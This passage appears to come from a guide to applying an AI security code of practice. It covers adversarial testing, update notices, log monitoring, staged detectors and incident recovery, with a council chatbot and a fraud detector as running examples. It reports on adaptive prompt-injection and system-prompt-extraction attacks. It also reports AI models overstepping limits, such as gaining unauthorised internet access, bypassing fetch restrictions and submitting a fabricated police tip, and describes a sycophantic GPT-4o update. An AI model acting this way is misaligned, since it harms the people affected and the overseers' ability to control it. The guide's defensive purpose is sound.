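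*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's safety rules). Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that relied on how the prompt was arranged, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95% with adapted ones. The council uses a defence of this general type when it marks the PDF as data in the prompt, so a good result on a fixed set of documents is weak evidence that it would stop adapted attacks.

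More recent results from Anthropic show the same effect. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker for coding tasks and later a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios:

| Model | Success rate, first attacker | Success rate, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with an extra safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
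| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 in the first test and much less safe in the second. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically powerful because it trained on the test scenarios. Even so, a success rate means little without a description of the attacker.

Human attackers have produced lower rates. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack generally counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user. There were 8,648 successes, with rates ranging from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, an advantage real attackers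 usually lack. But the rates include beginners' failed experiments, and someone who already has a working attack will do better. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, so an attacker may not need to practise on the council's model.

Defences outside the model may hold up better. The study of out-of-band defences tested one called Progent, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. This is encouraging for designs that limit what an agent can do, but it rests on only one adaptive attack. *AutoPI* (2026) warns that a test can overstate a system's robustness if it leaves out a whole type of attack, however well it adapts the others. It also cites a study in which adaptive attackers with full access to the model succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight agent defences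 tested.

The council should therefore treat its 300 documents as a minimum check and also give a skilled person several days to try to defeat the chatbot. This exercise produces a list of weaknesses, which nobody should convert into an annual success rate. If the developers fix the weaknesses, they need new documents for the retest, because a filter can end up blocking the old ones and nothing else. Keeping back 100 documents that the developers never see would help.

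### Leaks of training data and hidden details

Provision 9.4 recommends that Developers check whether a model's outputs let operators or users reverse engineer its training data or other non-public details. A chatbot's system prompt is the obvious example of such a detail. The council can put a random phrase in the prompt, have testers try to obtain it, and search the answers for it. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because a paraphrase could reveal the instructions without containing the phrase.

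Developers should expect this test to fail eventually. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), reports that an outsider published a coding product's full system prompt on the day its new model came out. The leaked prompt was about 30 times as long as the version the company had released. The safest approach is to keep passwords, keys and personal data out of the prompt, so that a leak does little harm.

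Testing for memorised training data takes more preparation. Before training its contract model, the small open-access team could add 50 invented settlement letters to the data, each with a random eight-digit reference number. After training, the team would give the model the start of each letter and check whether the model completes the number. The chance of guessing a number correctly is 1 in 100 million, so even one correct answer is strong evidence of memorisation. The team should include some letters once and others ten times, since models tend to memorise repeated text more easily.

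The fraud company can test for membership inference by comparing 1,000 payments from the training set with 1,000 similar payments that it left out. Both groups must come from the same period, or the test may only detect a change in spending habits. Suppose an attacker's method labels 80 of the training payments and 10 of the others as "in the training set". The method is right about only 53.5% of all the payments, barely better than chance. But it is right about 80 of the 90 payments it labels as training data, so those 80 cardholders have a privacy problem. The company should therefore check the accuracy of the method's most confident guesses as well as its average accuracy.

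If the detector leaks too much information, the guide suggests replacing exact scores with broad risk levels. This also slows model extraction, although a merchant could still find the threshold between "low" and "medium" with enough queries.

### Unintended influence

Provision 9.4.1 recommends checking that outputs don't give System Operators or End-users unintended influence over the system. In the guide's fraud example, a corrupt insider changes the detector's inputs to alter its predictions. A tester could log in as an ordinary investigator, try to change a shop's risk category and see whether this lowers the score of a suspicious payment. Investigators may also influence the next version of the detector by marking alerts as false, so the tester should check whether one person's labels can noticeably change it.

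At the council, an officer who favours an application might ask the chatbot to "summarise the strengths of this excellent scheme" and put the answer in a report to councillors. To test for this, the council could have the chatbot summarise the same 50 applications twice, once with a neutral request and once with a leading one, and check whether both summaries include the decisive facts. If the leading request produces summaries that leave out the objections, officers shouldn't be able to write their own requests for summaries that go into reports.

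The literal wording of 9.4.1 leaves out the applicant, who supplies the PDF but may never use the chatbot, so the council has to rely on its general security tests to cover the applicant's influence.

### Independent testers and the missing pass mark

DSIT recommends, but does not require, independent security testers with skills relevant to AI (9.2.1), and ETSI kept this as a recommendation in the European Standard. A small team could reasonably decline because of the cost, but the evidence favours outside testers. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Developers can also try to break their own systems, but they are likely to miss the same possibilities in testing that they missed in design.

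The guide suggests using accredited penetration testers, who try to break into a system with its owner's permission, and adding prompt injection to the annual test. An accredited tester may know little about language models, so the council should ask for examples of previous AI work. It should also give the tester the system prompt and a list of the controls, so that less of the paid time goes on working out how the chatbot is built and more on attacking it. The small team could invite volunteers from the open-source community, as the guide recommends.

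Independent testers make mistakes too. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier tests for Anthropic had used the models' reasoning mode, although they were labelled as running without it. A test report should therefore include the exact settings so that others can check them.

Neither the code nor the standard sets a pass mark. Provision 9.1 requires only that a system has "been tested", so a Developer could release a chatbot that failed every test and still comply with that provision. A single national threshold wouldn't work well, because an attack's success rate depends heavily on the attacker, and a false summary matters less than a stolen record. But DSIT could have required organisations to set their own criteria in advance and name the person who accepts any failure. An organisation that takes the code seriously should do both anyway.

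### Evidence for testing

An assessor could start by comparing the date of the pass criteria with the date of the first results. They could then choose one failed test and find out what changed, who approved the release and whether the retest used new documents. They could also run a few dummy applications of their own on the live configuration.

| Provision | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
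| 7.3 | Results from the organisation's own tests of each acquired model | The provider's published scores and nothing else |
| 9.1 | A test for every serious threat in the threat model, with criteria set in advance and a signed decision on each failure | A report that lists tests but no results |
| 9.2 | Tests of the live configuration, dated before launch | Results from a development copy with different permissions |
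| 9.2.1 | The testers' AI experience, the information they received and the time they had | A standard website test with "AI" added to the title |
| 9.3 | The developer's findings, and the operator's tests that followed from them | A summary that says only "passed" |
| 9.4 | Results of attempts to obtain hidden prompts and training records, including the most confident guesses | An average score offered as proof of privacy |
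| 9.4.1 | Tests run from ordinary staff accounts, with any restrictions that followed | Tests that consider only outside attackers |

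## Informing users and delivering updates

Officers who rely on the council's planning chatbot need to know its weaknesses and hear about changes to it. The code has five requirements on this, and all of them fall on System Operators, who must tell End-users:

- where and how the system will use, access and store their data, including any retraining on it or review by staff or partners (10.1)
- how to use, manage, integrate and configure the system (10.2)
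- what it is suitable for, its limitations and how it might fail (10.2.1)
- any update that affects security, with a clear explanation (10.2.2)
- any plan to update the model, before the update happens (7.4)

When the council rents a model, it has to get much of the information about data from the provider. Provision 10.1 requires an outside Developer to supply this information, but a provider that doesn't follow the code has no such duty, so the council may have to work from the provider's published terms. Data handling can also change from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with monitoring that can stop an agent's conversation for review. The council should recheck its data notice whenever it changes models.

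Applicants don't use the chatbot, so they aren't End-users and provision 10.1 doesn't cover them. The council must instead tell them about their data under data protection law.

For provision 10.2, the UK government's implementation guide suggests documenting how to manage passwords, keys, encryption and access. That suits an administrator installing a fraud detector, but a planning officer needs a page of plain instructions. The guide's example of a limitation is that a chatbot may struggle with complex or ambiguous queries, which is too vague to change how anyone uses it. A list of the failures that testers found would be better.

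### A sample notice

The council could cover all five requirements in one short notice:

> The planning summariser reads the text of PDFs that applicants upload. It can't see drawings, it sometimes misses conditions in long documents, and applicants can hide text that changes a summary. Check the cited pages before you decide, and don't use it for enforcement cases or legal advice. To start, open an application and choose "Summarise". You don't need to change any settings. We keep your requests and the summaries for 90 days, and the security team may read them when it investigates a problem. Our model provider receives your request and the PDF text, deletes both after 30 days and doesn't train models on them. On 7 December, we stopped the summariser reading comments inside PDFs, because someone could use them to alter a summary. Open the PDF if you need the comments. We plan to move to a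 newer language model on 18 January, and you can try it on the test page from 18 December. If we need to make an urgent security change sooner, we will tell you first, perhaps only minutes before.

The guide recommends formats that meet WCAG 2.1, a standard for making web content accessible to disabled people. The guide often suggests a downloadable PDF. Few officers will open one, so the council should also show each change on the chatbot's screen.

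### What a patch is for an AI system

Provision 11.1 requires Developers to provide security updates "where possible" and notify System Operators, who must deliver them to End-users. Planning officers have nothing to install, so delivering an update to them means changing the live service. If a client runs the fraud detector on its own servers, the company also has to find out whether the client has installed the new version.

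The guide's chatbot team patches its software packages weekly, but such patches don't fix weaknesses in the model itself. To deal with those, Developers can choose from several other changes, with roughly these costs:

| Change | Time | Cost | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | Minutes | Very low | Users lose a feature |
| Change a filter or accepted file type | Hours | Low | The system rejects some honest documents |
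| Edit the system prompt | Hours | Low | Unrelated answers change, and the model may ignore the edit |
| Return to an earlier model | Hours to a day | Low if it is still available | Old flaws return |
| Fine-tune the model | Days to weeks | Moderate | Other behaviour may get worse |
| Retrain from scratch | Overnight for a small detector, months for a large language model | Low to very high | Anything may change |

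Fast changes are often more dependable. In the guide's examples, a hiring chatbot stops accepting Word documents, and its operators switch off its email function after a prompt injection attack exploits that function. The surrounding software enforces both limits, so they are more reliable than an edit to the system prompt.

Customers who rent a model can't retrain it, and they may not be able to fine-tune it either. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI won't let even active customers create new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform.

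### When no update is possible

Provision 11.1.1 requires Developers to have contingency plans for security risks, particularly where they can't provide an update. The guide's example is an old version of the fraud detector on a platform that nobody can upgrade. It suggests isolating that part of the network and adding intrusion detection and closer monitoring. Isolation and intrusion detection help protect the server from break-ins, but an evasion attack arrives as an ordinary payment through the normal channel, so the company would also need a spending cap or manual checks on large payments.

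Warnings and updates are harder to deliver when a model's weights are open. Suppose the small open-access team learns that a certain phrase makes its contract model repeat confidential text from its training data. The team can remove the file from the hub and publish a corrected model, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. Some users will have fine-tuned or renamed their copies, and many will never hear about the problem.

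The team therefore has to prepare before release. It could set up a mailing list for security notices and ask users to join when they download the model. It could also keep an earlier version ready as a fallback and write a filter that users can add without replacing the model. A warning should give the hashes of the affected files, so that users can identify unmodified copies even if they've been renamed. The guide recommends advising customers who can't upgrade to run the old model in a sandbox, but that won't stop the model from showing confidential text to its user. The team can't protect people from someone who keeps the flawed version on purpose, so the best time to look for memorised data is before release.

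The guide also suggests updating open models and their code automatically and testing each new version before it goes live. The LiteLLM attacks are a reason to download updates automatically to a test machine but have a person decide whether to install them.

### A month's notice and an urgent fix

The guide suggests telling End-users about a model update at least a month ahead and letting them try the new version for at least a month. Waiting a month to fix a serious flaw would leave users exposed. The code itself avoids this problem, because provision 7.4 requires notice before an update but sets no minimum period, and provision 10.2.2 sets no deadline for telling End-users about a security update.

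An operator can follow both provisions by treating planned and urgent changes differently. For planned changes, it gives the full month, and the notice and the trial can run at the same time. For an urgent flaw, it would:

1. Contain the problem without changing the model, by removing a permission or tightening a filter. Provision 7.4 doesn't apply to this, so users can hear about it as it happens.
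2. If only a different model will help, post a short notice and then switch.
3. Explain the change properly within a day or two, and give users a way to report problems.
4. Make any further, less urgent model changes on the normal schedule.

The first notice shouldn't explain how the attack works. A named person should also have to approve each use of the urgent route. Otherwise, a team that is late with an ordinary upgrade could call it a security fix.

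Providers make similar exceptions. OpenAI shortens its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early if the model has a security or compliance problem.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Provision 11.2 recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat their security tests. A developer can underestimate an update, as OpenAI did in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

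The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI had also tested the combined model. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company relied on the positive evaluation and user-test results and released the model.

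By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous model that took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training and more guardrails. Making the fast changes first and leaving the slow ones for later worked because the old model was still available.

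The same change could matter for security, even though this wasn't a cyber attack. If the council's chatbot became more likely to agree with its users, an officer who favoured an application could more easily get a one-sided summary. The council's tests for hidden instructions might not detect the change.

### When is an update major?

The code doesn't define "major", so each organisation needs its own rule. The council and the fraud company could run the full set of tests if any of these is true:

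- The underlying model changes, even if its name doesn't.
- The training uses a new source of data, a new definition of a correct answer or a new kind of feedback.
- The system gets a new type of input, a new tool or a new group of users.
- Someone removes or weakens a safeguard.
- The new version does clearly worse than the old one on the same tests.
- A tester thinks something is wrong, even if the scores look good.
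- Six months or ten smaller updates have passed since the last full test.

GPT-4o is the reason for the last two. Under this rule, the fraud company's routine monthly retraining would usually need only the shorter checks.

To compare test results, the council can run both versions on the same dummy applications and look only at those where one version passes and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, each such case is equally likely to favour either. With five such cases, the chance that all five would favour the old version is then (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so a result like that justifies a full test.

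### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Provision 11.3 recommends that Developers help operators evaluate changes, for instance by offering preview access and versioned APIs. With a versioned API, a customer can pin a version by requesting an exact model, often one with a date in its name, instead of an alias such as "latest" that the provider can point to a new model. OpenAI, for example, updated its "chat-latest" alias on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026.

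Pinning a model version delays changes, but providers eventually retire every version. The table uses OpenAI's and Microsoft's published policies, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's Gemini API release notes.

| Provider | Notice | At retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised ones and as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
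| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | An automatic upgrade or a failure, depending on the customer's settings |
| Google | From the same day to over three months in 2026 | Requests fail or go to a newer model |

These policies need careful reading. OpenAI gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although both seem to be generally available models. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the version of Google Cloud's service that Google manages, because those platforms set their own. A model with "preview" in its name is experimental and its provider may withdraw it quickly, so the council shouldn't build a service on it. Such a model is different from the preview access that 11.3 recommends.

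Even requesting a model by its exact name doesn't always guarantee getting that model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists two later cases, with 29 days' notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 for Gemini 4 Argon. An operator that gets two weeks' notice can't give its users a month's, so it can only tell them immediately and choose a different provider next time.

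Smaller changes can happen under the same name too. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images and advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations. A router, which picks a model for each request, can also change which models customers use. InfoQ (2026) reported that an update to Microsoft's router gave customers on the default settings two models they had never evaluated, with no new version number. Customers who had restricted the router to a chosen list were unaffected.

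### When a provider withdraws a version

Suppose the council's provider gives 60 days' notice. The council could spend 25 days on its own tests, then give officers 30 days' notice and a trial, which leaves five days in reserve. It would:

1. Find every system that uses the old version. Anthropic's customers can export their usage by API key and model, which may reveal a forgotten test program.
2. Run the old and new models on the same applications, and revise the system prompt if the new model responds to it differently.
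3. Treat the change as major and repeat the security tests.
4. Tell officers what will change and open the trial.
5. Switch a few officers first, and keep the old version available until its retirement date.
6. Test a second model as a fallback, because the council can't return to the old one after that date.

The council should also decide what happens if it misses the deadline. Microsoft lets customers of its standard service choose to upgrade automatically when a new default version appears, upgrade automatically when the old version is retired, or not upgrade, in which case the service stops. Upgrading at retirement is the default. For the planning chatbot, letting the service stop is safer, because officers can read the PDFs themselves and will notice the failure at once, whereas they might not notice an untested model. The fraud company can make the same choice only if its fallback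 rules work when the detector is offline.

Consumers often get less warning than business customers. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) told ChatGPT users that it would withdraw GPT-4o in 15 days, while its API customers kept access. That notice would satisfy provision 7.4 but fall short of the one month given in the guide. The company had previously removed the model in August 2025 and restored it after users objected. Willison noted that losing it without warning could be unpleasant for people who relied on it for advice about their lives.

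### Evidence for notices and updates

An assessor could take the most recent model change and compare the dates of the provider's announcement, the test results, the notice to users and the switch. They could also ask a few users what the system does with their data and what it gets wrong. Microsoft Tech Community recommends recording each model's upgrade policy, fallback, retirement stage and owner in the inventory.

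| Provision | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | Dated notices sent before each model change, with details of the trial | Users found out from the answers |
| 10.1 | A data notice that matches the live settings and the provider's current terms | A notice that predates the current model |
| 10.2, 10.2.1 | Separate guidance for administrators and everyday users, with failures found in testing | "AI can make mistakes" as the only limitation |
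| 10.2.2 | Security notices that explain what changed and what users should do | "Bug fixes and improvements" |
| 11.1 | Update records, and proof that clients with their own copies installed them | Nobody knows which versions clients run |
| 11.1.1 | A plan for each component that nobody can update, with controls that suit the attack | Extra logging as the answer to every flaw |
| 11.2 | A written definition of "major", and full test results for each update that met it | No update has ever counted as major |
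| 11.3 | Exact model versions, preview results and a tested fallback for each retirement date | A live service that uses a "latest" alias |

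## Monitoring, incident response and recovery

The council's tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought of before launch, so it has to monitor the live system to find others. DSIT requires System Operators to log system and user actions to support investigations, fixes and compliance (12.1), and recommends that they analyse the logs (12.2). It also recommends that System Operators and Developers monitor a model's internal states where this would help (12.3) and track its performance over time (12.4).

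In practice an organisation can't skip the recommendations on monitoring, because provision 6.5 requires Developers and System Operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan. An organisation can't use either plan until someone notices an incident, and one that never reads its logs will usually hear about incidents from outsiders.

### What to log

For a chatbot, the UK government's implementation guide suggests logging details such as timestamps, session IDs and response times. It advises against logging full prompts or responses unless they are anonymised or necessary for troubleshooting. Those details would reveal a flood of requests, but not what a hidden instruction made the chatbot do. If the council lets its planning chatbot draft emails and book site visits, the log needs more:

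| Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time, session and request | 14:02:11, session 8841, request 3 | The order of events |
| Identities | Officer 27, planning agent | Whose permissions applied |
| Versions | Model, system prompt and retrieval store | Which configuration to reproduce |
| Outside text | Hashes of the PDF and of each policy passage | Where an instruction could have come from |
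| Tool call | Draft email, with recipient and attachments | What the chatbot tried to do |
| Permission check | Blocked: recipient not on this case | Whether the software stopped it |
| Network requests | Every address contacted, after redirects | Where data could have gone |
| Approval | Officer 27 at 14:03:40, with a hash of the message on screen | What a person agreed to |
| Text | The request and the summary | What the officer asked and read |
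| Cost and errors | 41,000 tokens, no errors | Whether someone is exhausting the budget |

The log should include blocked actions as well as successful ones, since a blocked email may be the first sign of an attack. The chatbot shouldn't be able to edit the log.

Logging the text puts privacy at risk. Planning applications contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, for example when someone needs a downstairs bathroom. The log creates a second copy of this information that more engineers can read and an intruder can steal. It also records how each officer works. Software can remove phone numbers fairly reliably, but it may miss a sentence such as "the owner of the corner shop has had a stroke".

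The guide's chatbot keeps its metadata for a year. The council could also keep every field for a year except the text, which it has told officers it will delete after 90 days. That may be too soon, because in one of the guide's scenarios the authorities tell an organisation that someone has used its chatbot to spread misinformation for the past six months. The council would already have deleted half the text from that period. It could keep flagged conversations for a year and suspend deletion when an incident begins, provided it adds both exceptions to its notice.

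### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

Suppose a large chatbot service has 100,000 conversations a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alarms and 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%.

Checking the alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 10 false alarms a day, while catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly change the workload.

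Few detectors are that precise, so a large service needs staged review. A cheap first detector reads everything and a slower, more accurate one reads only what the first has flagged. People then check what remains. If the second detector catches 95% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the honest conversations, the numbers are:

| | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 99,990 | 10 |
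| Flagged by the first detector | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Flagged by both | 20 | 9.4 |

People now have about 29 conversations to read, which takes two and a half hours, and nearly a third are real attacks. The first detector should be set to risk false alarms rather than missed attacks, because the second never receives attacks that the first misses. The 2% is optimistic if both detectors make the same mistakes. At 10%, there would be 100 false alarms instead of 20.

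The second detector is often a language model, so an attacker can try to influence it with text too. The detector should have no tools, and the surrounding software should accept only a label and a reason from it.

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its own records in two stages. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

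The council's position is much easier. If it received 3,000 applications a year and 30 contained an attack, the same 99% detector would raise about 30 true and 30 false alarms. One person could check them all, so the council doesn't need a second detector.

An alert comes too late if the action can't be undone. Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending every flagged conversation would be a poor policy for the large service, because it would cut off 1,000 honest users a day. The service could instead hold only the risky action, such as an outgoing email, until someone has reviewed it.

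### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

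Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, and criticised what they called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

Anthropic must have kept a record of the test, because it could quote the tip word for word. It therefore did well on logging (12.1), but it did badly on analysis (12.2). An alert on every submitted form would have flagged the tip at once, but might have buried it among alerts for harmless searches, since a search box is also a form. A second stage could have picked out forms on police and government sites.

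Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists three other types of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get round limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Logging each address after redirects helps with shortened links, because otherwise the log shows only the shortening service. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

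The earlier security-test incidents show a different weakness, in how investigators chose which logs to search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It missed another set of tests that also had access, and so did not find a January incident until August. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfigured environment gave it access. Investigators should therefore use network records, rather than the intended setup, to decide which logs to search.

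### Reading a model's internal states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether, say, the user is asking for help with a cyber attack. The simplest kind calculates a weighted sum,

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*,

where the *a*s are the activations, and raises an alarm if *s* exceeds a threshold. To train one, a Developer collects labelled examples of malicious and honest conversations, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. A standard statistical method then finds the weights (*w*) and the constant (*b*) that best separate the two groups. The model itself doesn't change. The Developer sets the threshold using ordinary traffic that played no part in the training.

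A probe takes little extra compute to run, because the model has already calculated the activations. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested this kind of probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Those rates are close to those of the detector in the example above, so on its own the probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. The researchers didn't consider it good enough for a robust defence.

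Probes work better as one part of a staged system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines them with a separate classifier to block attempts to get dangerous information out of a model. The full system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that existing probe designs worked poorly when inputs were much longer than the training examples. New designs and more varied training data helped, and Google has since used probes in Gemini. Both companies were looking for users who misuse a model, so neither result shows how well a probe would find an instruction hidden in a planning application.

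Only someone who runs a model can read its activations. The commercial model provider and the small open-access team can, but the council can't because its provider's API returns only text. The guide acknowledges this and suggests no action for the chatbot. The council can still ask whether its provider monitors internal states and would pass on alerts about the council's account. The fraud company's decision trees have no activations, but the guide suggests tracking how much each input contributes to the scores. If location suddenly contributes less, fraudsters may be hiding theirs, or somebody may have tampered with the model.

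The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how oversight could weaken as models become more capable, so an organisation shouldn't depend on any one of these methods.

### Sudden and gradual changes

The guide exempts the chatbot from drift detection because users' prompts don't train the model. This is too lenient, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. The council could run the same 40 dummy applications every week and compare the results with those from launch. Comparing them only with the previous week would hide a slow decline. A detector that loses half a percentage point a month changes little from week to week, but it is six points worse after a year.

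The fraud company can't measure its current accuracy directly, because cardholders may take weeks to dispute a payment. It can watch the scores in the meantime. Suppose the alarm threshold is 70 and about 2,000 of each day's 100,000 payments score between 65 and 69. If that number rises to 2,600 while the total stays the same, someone may have learned where the threshold is.

### When fraud signals rise by 20%

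In the guide's example of an incident plan, a 20% rise in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The team isolates the recent training data, finds skewed entries, restores an earlier version of the model, notifies other teams and adds stricter data checks.

Whether 20% is a sensible trigger depends on volume. If the detector normally flags 400 payments a day, it will almost never flag 480 by chance. If a small client's detector normally flags 25, it will flag 30 or more by chance on nearly one day in five. The trigger should also respond to drops, because a gang that poisons the detector to let its payments through will reduce the number of flags.

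A rise may also be real, for example after criminals steal a shop's card records. Returning to an older model could then remove the version that is best at catching the new fraud. The company could follow this order:

1. Suspend log deletion and save copies of the live model, its data and its settings.
2. Run the previous version on the same recent payments. If it also flags 20% more, the payments have changed. If only the new version does, suspect the model.
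3. If the model is the problem, stop retraining and isolate all the data added since the previous version.
4. Restore the previous version, and have people check large payments.
5. Search the isolated data for planted payments.
6. Retrain without the bad records and repeat the security tests.
7. Score the affected payments again and tell clients which decisions were wrong.

The last step is part of provision 10.3, which recommends supporting End-users and Affected Entities during and after an incident, through a process documented and agreed in contracts with End-users. Under the guide, experts would explain the false results to banks and help them adjust their thresholds. The council would list every decision that relied on a false summary and have an officer reread those applications. Applicants have no contract with the council for the chatbot, so the council has to include support for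 them in its own plan.

### When the rented model fails

If a chatbot's outside model stops working or gives unreliable answers, the guide's plan is to switch to a backup provider or a local model that the developers have already connected. If neither is available, the chatbot falls back on scripted messages or simple rules. The shop could still look up an order by its number, and the council could display "The summariser is unavailable. Please read the full application."

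An untested backup model may be worse than a script. The council has to run its security tests on the second model, agree data terms with the second provider and name it in the notice to officers. It should also check what the two routes share. If both go through one copy of LiteLLM, a malicious release would compromise both.

Switching models is a good response to an outage but a poor one to prompt injection, because an attack that works on one model often works on another. For injection, the guide suggests temporarily disabling automated responses. Software can switch providers automatically after several failed requests, but a person should decide whether the model's answers can still be trusted.

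Provision 6.5 requires organisations to test these plans. A tabletop discussion will show whether people know their roles, but to find out whether the backup works, the council has to block its main provider for an hour and use the backup instead.

### A known good state after slow poisoning

Provision 5.3 requires System Operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and 5.3.1 recommends that they make sure they can restore a known good state. For a chatbot, the guide suggests backing up the system prompt, templates, retrieval data, embeddings, settings and API access details. The council can't back up the rented model. It should restore versions of the other parts that it tested together, and issue new API keys, because restoring the old ones may give a thief access again.

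The guide tells the fraud company to keep its latest clean dataset, but the company may not know which one that is. Suppose a gang adds 40 undisputed payments with a secret feature every month from February. With invented figures:

| Version | Planted payments so far | Ordinary fraud caught | Fraud with the feature caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 80% | 79% |
| February | 40 | 80% | 74% |
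| March | 80 | 81% | 61% |
| April | 120 | 80% | 38% |
| May | 160 | 80% | 12% |

The company's monthly tests produce only the figures in the third column, so every version looks good. It can't calculate the last column until it learns about the feature, perhaps in June. If it keeps only three months of backups, all the versions it has left by then are poisoned.

Old versions of a small detector take up almost no space, so the company should keep them all, with each month's training data stored separately. Once it knows the feature, it can test every version and find that January's is clean. But January's detector wasn't trained on the tricks fraudsters have invented since. The company could use it for a few days, with spending caps, while removing the planted payments and retraining on the rest. The guide acknowledges that there may be no good version to restore and that the organisation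 may have to train a new model.

### Accepting reports from outsiders

Under provision 6.4, Developers and System Operators must publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders can report a flaw and what will happen next. The guide recommends including deadlines for acknowledging and resolving reports, and refers readers to an NCSC toolkit and the international standard ISO/IEC 29147. In the guide's open-access example, a small team promises to respond within 48 hours.

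The code doesn't require the vulnerability disclosure policy to cover flaws specific to AI, and companies differ on which ones they accept. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of a model's answers. Google's reward programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, pays for reports of attacks that make a product take harmful actions, but directs complaints about content to ordinary feedback. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak after outside researchers reported it, although the attack consisted only of an email in plain English.

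The best test of whether a report is a security issue is what an attacker could achieve. The council could accept any report that an outsider's text changes a summary, reveals another applicant's data or triggers a tool. It would send reports of wrong answers with no attacker involved to the service team. Researchers also need somewhere safe to test, such as a page for dummy applications, or they will have to experiment on live ones.

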